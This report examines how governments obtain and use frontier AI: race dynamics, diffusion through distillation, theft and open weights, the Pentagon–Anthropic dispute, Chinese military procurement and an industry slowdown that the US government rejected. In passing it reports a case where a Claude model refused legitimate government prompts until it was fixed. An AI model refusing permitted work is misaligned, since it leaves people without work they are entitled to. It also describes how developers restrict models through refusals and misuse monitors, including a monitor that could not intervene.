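# Military and State Use of AI in the AI Race, and Why Frontier Progress Is Hard to Keep from Governments

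## What does it mean for a state to benefit from frontier AI?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the methods for building it. Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all of it. Governments want it for war, intelligence and internal security, and many now have a state AI programme, meaning the AI work a government runs, commissions or buys for those purposes. The leader is the state whose companies are at the frontier, and the follower is the state behind it. In 2026 the United States is the leader and China is the follower. Each worries about what the other will have next year, which pushes developers and governments to move faster, or take less care, than they otherwise would. This pressure is usually called race dynamics.

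Whether the worry is reasonable depends on who can use an advance once someone has made it. A government may get it from companies at home, and a rival may also get it by buying it, hiring people who understand it, reading published research, copying it or stealing it. Both possibilities are easier to judge with some idea of what an AI model is and what it takes to make one.

### What goes into a model, and what comes out

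A general-purpose model starts as a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and code and run them through the network. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, uses less computing and more human labour. People rate the model's answers, or the algorithm rewards it for solving maths and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

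The ingredients of frontier AI are chips, data, methods and skilled people, and some of these spread much more easily than others. Chips are physical objects, and the processing power they supply ("compute") is very unevenly distributed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the US share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. Much of the data comes from the internet. Methods are partly in published papers, partly in company secrets, and partly in the heads of researchers who change jobs. Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can keep a particular fact inside a firm, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop the spread of tacit expertise, the working knowledge of what tends to succeed.

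Training a frontier model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without the data or the team that produced it. Recent reasoning systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per use, so a state with stolen weights and few chips could run only a few copies. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that analysts track a country's "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can keep producing model output of a given quality.

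Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and the publisher cannot recall. Even when the weights are private, customers see the model's answers and can use them for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it can help a developer get closer to the best existing model but cannot by itself surpass it.

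### One model, many uses

Most older military AI did one job, such as picking out vehicles in aerial photographs, but a general-purpose model can do many. A model that can find the twenty documents that matter among ten thousand is useful both to a law firm checking contracts and to an intelligence agency sorting intercepted messages. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in either repairing it or breaking into it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model is unusually good at hacking, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train it for this and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Targeting draws on the same abilities, since it involves merging satellite images, drone footage and text into one picture and ranking what is in it. *The Great AI Game*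 (Späth, 2026) describes a Pentagon system that does this with the help of Anthropic's Claude chatbot.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. With most dual-use goods, a regulator can at least try to list the dangerous part, such as a particular alloy or a sensor above a certain precision, but a general model has no separate military part to withhold. Developers do add safeguards that make a model refuse some requests, but these are easier to remove once the weights are public. Companies also can't easily improve only the harmless abilities. Pruet and colleagues observe that gains in maths, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together, so work for commercial customers also improves the abilities that a security service wants. They caution that this pattern may not last, and discuss the alternative of "spiky" AI that is extraordinarily strong in a few narrow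 areas.

Private money pays for most frontier AI research. Pruet and colleagues report that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024 and that the largest cloud companies spent several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The US defence department's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Governments therefore stand to gain from a research effort comparable in size to their own that they mostly did not fund.

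A state needs more than access to benefit from frontier AI. A targeting cell also needs sensor feeds, classified data, secure networks and officers who know when to distrust the output, none of which come with a model's weights. Absorptive capacity is the skills, organisation and equipment a state needs to use the technology it acquires. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought assimilation mattered more to the military than the technology itself, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone with a wired jaw. In the sense that matters for a race, a state benefits from frontier AI when it can do something for its security that it could not do, or do as well, with what it already had.

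The common comparison between AI and a nuclear programme is only partly apt. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists private-sector leadership, general use and open availability among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is also much easier to copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can restrict access to, whereas a trained model is software. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. The leading state can therefore try to control the supply of chips, though they can be smuggled and other countries can eventually learn to make them.

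### Two claims that sound alike

People who say that AI progress is hard to keep from governments may mean either of two things.

The domestic-access claim is that a government cannot easily be denied access to the AI of companies on its own territory, because those companies need licences, contracts, electricity and permission to export, and the state influences all of them. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. This is good evidence that a government can restrict who uses a model, but the directive did not test whether a government can make a company serve the army against its will.

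The rival-access claim is that a rival government cannot easily be kept from the same progress. The leading country's laws mostly don't apply abroad, and the outcome depends on things like customs inspections, visa rules, computer security and what researchers choose to publish. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. A defence contract between the US government and a Californian company is not evidence of what the Chinese government has, and a company's refusal to work for its own military doesn't make its methods harder for a foreign military to copy.

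The government of a country that trails in frontier AI also has power over its own companies, and China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to share technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. So a rival army does not need its own spies inside a leading laboratory. It may be enough for a commercial developer in its country to catch up by ordinary means and for the government to then draw on the result. Both steps need evidence, but writers who show that Chinese companies are close behind American ones sometimes assume that the Chinese government can draw on what those companies build.

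### The argument in steps

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others, by any route, legal or not. Leakage is the part of diffusion that the leader did not intend or tried to prevent, such as the theft of a model's weights. A state can gain a capability by buying it from companies at home or pressuring them for it. Capabilities also spread through chips that buyers import, smuggle or rent through a cloud service abroad, researchers who move, published work, open-weight models, distillation, and theft by hackers or insiders. The leader can respond with tighter security and with export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods or technology to certain countries, users or uses.

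The argument that frontier progress is hard to keep from governments then runs as follows.

1. States want frontier AI for their security.
2. Several channels carry it to them.
3. When the leader closes one channel, effort moves to another.
4. A lead is therefore temporary.
5. The leader's own progress therefore helps its rival, which has more to learn from the further ahead the leader gets.

Each step could fail while the one before it held.

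Budgets and contracts can show that states want AI, but it takes more evidence to show that they want *frontier* AI, because an older model might be good enough. AI Frontiers' commentary suggests that open models slightly behind the best might suffice for most core military functions, including intelligence and logistics. According to Späth, the United States and China compete for the frontier itself, while all other countries can get strategically sufficient AI without building a frontier model. The test is whether an armed force achieves things with this year's model that it could not achieve with last year's.

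It is hard to tell whether an advance came through one of the channels or was invented independently, because two laboratories with similar chips and the same published papers will often find the same technique. Convincing evidence of transfer is therefore specific, such as restricted chips in a rival's data centre or records of large numbers of queries used to train another model. It also has to show how much was transferred, since a channel may carry too little to matter.

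The claim that effort moves elsewhere has some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by stockpiling, using cloud services to get round them and speeding up innovation at home, and that the affected companies later spent more on research and filed more patents. But spending and patents measure effort, and a firm may work harder and still fall behind. Stockpiles also run down, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced chips are hard to hoard usefully because companies must keep buying each new generation to stay competitive. Settling the matter would require comparing the follower's overall rate of progress after a channel closed with the rate it would have had otherwise, which nobody observes. If effort were only partly displaced, controls would still have some value. Even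 AI Frontiers' commentary, which is sceptical of controls, grants that they give the controlling country some time.

A lead is easier to measure, as the number of months since the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. *Open-weight models*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, put the best downloadable models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its combined capability index for January to May 2026, and in October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skill. These figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the figures are a fair proxy for what the follower state can count on having. They exclude anything either side has not released.

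The lead is temporary in the sense that any particular ability stays exclusive for only a few months. On these figures, the gap itself has not closed, since a follower that is always four months behind eventually gets every ability but never catches up. The length of the gap also doesn't show how much it matters. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on about twenty tasks.

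The evidence is thinnest for the last step, that the leader's progress speeds up the follower. An economist's model makes the idea precise. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the follower's progress, for as long as it is behind, as

$$\dot{F}_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

where $F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ is the follower's, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about a tenth in Gan's worked example. The bigger the gap, the more there is to pick up. With the follower six months behind, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. That number looks like a finding and is really a consequence of the inputs. Gan assumed the six-month lag, assumed also that the follower would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, and solved for the values that fit both. Other assumptions would give another share. To measure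 it, one would want a leader that abruptly slowed down or stopped publishing, and then a look at whether the follower slowed as well. Even that comparison could mislead, because cheaper chips and openly published research speed up both sides at once, and the follower would then keep pace for reasons that have little to do with the leader.

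## How do governments get frontier AI from companies at home?

Governments mostly buy frontier AI. They can pay for access to a model as any large customer does, and use the contract to negotiate what the developer will let them do with it. They can also use legal powers to forbid a company to sell to others, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, or to try to order the company to supply the state. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, and its armed forces often buy from private integrators, firms that build finished systems around models that others trained.

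### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The total was small compared with private investment in AI. The contracts paid the companies to adapt their existing models to military work and to show Pentagon staff how to use them.

The terms were hard to find out. The Pentagon made these awards as "other transaction agreements", which sit outside the normal procurement rules, and the journalist Jack Poulson points out that the government's public spending database does not have to list them. A lawsuit forced the release of more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies promised access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform and what is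 likely to come next, and joint "tabletop" exercises that simulate a crisis. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces.

One stated purpose of the contracts was "to avoid strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. Such contracts give a state early warning as well as software, and a rival can't get that warning by downloading a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the warnings may not be worth much, because companies have an interest in which risks they report. The exchange of people may matter more. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, allows the company to place its engineers inside military units, including the combatant commands that run operations in each region. Those engineers can directly supply the working knowledge that doesn't come with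 a model's weights.

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that set a target of putting new models into military use within 30 days of their public release. (The Trump administration calls his department the Department of War.) The target is some evidence that the Pentagon wants frontier models rather than older ones. The strategy also directed officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under that clause, the developer cannot restrict the military's use of a model beyond what the law requires.

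The Pentagon's agreements for classified networks followed in May 2026. CyberWire, a security news service, lists seven firms: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Some counts add Oracle as an eighth. Some of these firms train models and others supply chips or cloud servers, so the Pentagon now has contracts for most of what it needs to run frontier AI on its classified systems.

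The Pentagon has adopted AI widely on its unclassified systems. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports how many people had used the Pentagon's chatbot platform by July, and *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the next expansion. User counts don't measure how much work gets done, and the Pentagon was still short of absorptive capacity after it had the models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that twenty minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

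### How a developer can set limits

A developer can limit what a customer does with a model by training it to refuse certain requests, running a monitor that watches for misuse and intervenes, or writing a usage policy into the contract. The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has all three. The version for national security customers, Claude Gov, had a much weaker monitor. It recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Anthropic therefore relied on the customer's promise to follow its restrictions on military use and had no technical means of enforcing them.

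Refusals trained into a model are harder for a customer to ignore. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some legitimate prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An army has more reason to worry about a model that refuses an order. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" in one of the released contract papers. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the clause was only in a draft, it is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely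 refused.

### Anthropic says no

When the dispute began, American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision.

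In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email for about three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

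Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems.

Anthropic wanted to keep its limits partly because it did not think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans, so a promise to stay within the law would permit uses that lawmakers had never considered. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

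The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officers should choose how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier that can rule out lawful uses holds a veto over them. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI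 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses.

That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it may not justify a security label. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued before the appeals court in May that if the government did not trust the model, it could stop buying it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the issue was trust, that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

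### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. One law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin of the federal district court in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. She drew on the Pentagon's own conduct, noting that on the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had sent Amodei revised contract language and written that the two sides were "very close".

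The other law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that the company meant well. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Judge Lin's finding.

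The courts also differed on the technology. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that a delivered model does not change and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it. The appeals judges answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever, and that each new one comes with whatever behaviour Anthropic has trained into it. Both courts are right about how the technology works. A developer can't switch off a delivered model in the middle of a battle, but a government that wants frontier capability keeps needing new versions, and that need gives the developer most of its bargaining power over its own government.

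In her dissent, Judge Henderson worried about how the majority's reading would affect that bargaining power. Under that reading, she wrote, whichever company replaces Anthropic must also agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's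 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the California decision. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld stays in force. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

### Military procurement in China

The Chinese state has wider formal powers over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has no realistic way to bring a case like Anthropic's. Military-civil fusion has been national policy since the mid-2010s, and Xi Jinping became chair of a central commission for it in 2017. In the public record, military units publish requests and suppliers bid for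 the work, which looks more like ordinary purchasing than the automatic transfer of private laboratories' work to the army that the policy's name suggests.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied thousands of such requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). It found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted AI for most of what an armed force does, including supporting commanders' decisions, merging sensor data, recognising targets and operating uncrewed vehicles. A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years to see who won the work. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were the largest suppliers, but many smaller private firms also won contracts, a good number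 of them founded since 2010. Military-civil fusion therefore reaches beyond the old defence industry, mostly through companies little known outside China.

Both samples end before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1. They show broad demand for AI but provide little evidence about frontier language models. Reuters covered the later period in an October 2025 review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, the model family from the much larger company Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, examined several hundred tenders that the PLA's procurement network issued over six months of 2025 and found more contractors promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. However, some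 of the papers and patents that Reuters reviewed mention Nvidia chips.

The best-known product in these records is a military vehicle that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented in February 2025. Norinco said the vehicle ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Both figures come from the people who built the systems. The planning result also omits the most important measure, the quality of the assessments.

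DeepSeek's role is unclear. In June 2025 a US State Department official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and pointed to more than 150 mentions of it in procurement records. But because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an integrator can adapt the model and sell the result to the army without telling DeepSeek, and the procurement records would look much the same. Publishing weights also weakens any refusal to supply a government, because that government can already download the model. Anthropic could withhold its next version because it keeps its weights private.

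Tenders and patents are weak evidence of working systems. A request for proposals shows what a military office wanted, an award shows that it agreed to pay a supplier, and a patent shows that someone thought an idea worth protecting. The supplier may deliver late, deliver a poor product, or name a fashionable model to win the bid. A tender that mentions DeepSeek might be for a targeting aid or a tool for summarising memos. Reuters could not confirm that all the products it described exist. A count of public tenders could also understate what the PLA has, because the most sensitive purchases are secret. Results from exercises, or recovered equipment, would be much stronger evidence.

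According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The bombing came after Hegseth had announced the ban.

### What one refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal never left the American government without frontier AI. OpenAI reportedly completed its deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google and xAI reached theirs within weeks. Moving the work took longer. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months during the changeover. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, had moved months earlier. News reports in April also described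 the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model while another part of the government was defending the ban in court.

The dispute did change how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael told Vincent that, whatever one thought of the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake because the leader changes so often. The Pentagon now has several suppliers for its classified networks, which protects it if one company falls behind and gives the next company to refuse less leverage than Anthropic had. Other developers have also seen what a refusal can cost. In its request for an emergency stay, Anthropic gave evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon award.

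It is less clear whether the refusal kept AI out of the two uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". The text that might settle this is not public. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

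The dispute also left open whether the government can force an unwilling developer to work for it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose the supply-chain label instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act can compel a company to provide a model on terms it rejects, or to train a new one. He had little need to test the Act because three other developers were ready to sign. A government with only one frontier developer, or with several that all refused, would have a much stronger reason to try compulsion.

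## How does military interest speed up an AI race?

A government can speed up frontier AI without paying for much of it, because military rivalry affects what officials fear, which rules they are willing to write, and how they react when a developer proposes to slow down.

### Fear of what the other side has

When a state does something to protect itself, its rivals often feel less safe and respond in kind, which then seems to confirm the first state's fears. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can start a build-up that neither side wanted. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how, when one state fields or demonstrates a new weapons capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and each round can harden both sides' view of the other as a threat.

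AI is prone to this kind of misreading because outsiders can't easily tell what a general-purpose model is for. A minefield is plainly defensive, but a model that a country uses to find flaws in its own software will also find them in its neighbour's.

American limits on chip exports to China illustrate the dilemma. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes the limits as both a response to the fear that the chips would help modernise China's army and part of a wider American ambition to win the AI race. Washington can present the limits as self-protection, but Beijing has good reason to plan for the wider ambition. Chinese firms then stockpiled chips and sped up their own research, which an American analyst could read as preparation for a conflict.

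The same thing can happen with the speed of combat. Since the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles when people would be too slow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expects this kind of machine combat to spread over several decades. His reason is that a force that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with automated trading and introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge, but Scharre knows of no good way to do the same in a war.

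States also have to guess at their rivals' AI capabilities. A general can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but Scharre points out that it is very hard to know without fighting whose drone-swarming algorithm is better. Public rankings are an incomplete guide because developers keep some of their models unreleased. Underestimating a rival may lose a war, while overestimating it wastes money, so officials who are unsure will tend to plan for the worst.

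Intelligence agencies can make this worse. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN, which used indicators such as the supply in American blood banks and the location of senior leaders to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was. The KGB judged its agents partly on how much information they sent in, so they sent in a lot, much of it bogus. Scharre uses this example to warn against using AI to predict attacks, but it also applies to people who assess a rival's AI, for example by counting how often Chinese tenders mention DeepSeek.

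Better surveillance may ease some of these fears. American intelligence agencies detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and shared what they knew with European allies. But although satellites can detect troops and data centres, they can't show what a model can do.

### Trump refuses a slowdown

AI developers asked for a slower race in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that independent evaluators would get permanent, employee-level access inside the company, as part of a broader plan to slow AI development. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, and that Altman thought the companies might be close to announcing a pact.

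President Trump rejected the idea a week later. He wrote that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry and compared the calls for a slowdown to politically driven "hoaxes". Ma reports that he also predicted AI could eventually make up as much as 25% of the American economy. Trump said he intended to keep the United States ahead of China.

In the same post, he announced an "AI Force" to watch for bad behaviour and likened it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) noted that its tasks were unclear and that a new armed service would need an act of Congress. Trump set up a committee instead. On 29 September he hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. On the same day he ordered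 federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). By the time he named the committee's leaders on 4 October, its name had changed to the Super Intelligence Force.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump described their task as coordinating federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026),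 the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, and the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force asked the President's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

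The Force could slow developers down if their incident reports lead to binding requirements. So far it has given security officials a large say in AI policy. Half its leaders come from defence and intelligence, and the official who will receive reports of model failures works for a department that buys those models.

Trump's refusal is weaker evidence of military pressure than it looks, because the reasons he gave were mostly about growth and his line about China did not mention the armed forces. He also did not stop companies from slowing down on their own. A group of AI subscribers made that harder on 18 September, when they sued four developers, arguing that a joint slowdown would break antitrust law. The government could have removed that legal risk by supporting an exemption, or made a pact unnecessary by requiring all developers to slow down.

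Political protection of the AI industry may eventually require public money. Bego describes the rise of "patriotic tech", meaning commercial AI companies that work closely with their country's armed forces and present themselves as serving its security. If investors lose confidence in AI, she expects strategic rivalry to pressure governments to prop up the market. This protection is less reliable for any one company than for the industry as a whole. For example, the same administration restricted exports of Anthropic's best models and tried to drive the company out of defence work.

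### The argument that rules help China

American politicians often argue that slowing down or regulating AI would give China the lead. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Senator Ted Cruz's view that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race without the ban. Companies use the argument too. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

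In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing any risk. That makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down a lot, and moving faster with fewer safeguards makes the country safer overall.

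Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He cites figures showing that the performance lead of American systems over Chinese ones shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. He also argues that deregulation makes a country less secure by exposing it to its own technology. In the short term, it makes disinformation and hacking easier. Later, it removes checks that help keep biological weapons out of reach, such as the screening of DNA orders. In the long term, it could leave states deploying systems they can't control. If two rivals both deregulate, neither gains a lasting lead and both are more exposed to these dangers.

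The evidence on how rules affect innovation is the weakest part of this argument. Much of it concerns environmental law, and the technologies involved, such as cleaner engines, are not much like frontier models. The point about short leads also supports both sides. If a lead lasts only months, moving faster gains little, but a pause of a few months could also lose the lead. Whether losing it would matter depends on what a state can do with a few months' lead.

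Governments can also exempt their armed forces from AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers fall outside its normal procurement rules, and Bego credits part of the growth of Ukraine's defence industry to permissive rules that let firms test and sell new systems quickly. Exemptions like these get finished models into the field sooner. They probably do less to speed up development of the next model, because a developer that also sells that model to civilians still has to follow the civilian rules.

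### Small wars as testing grounds

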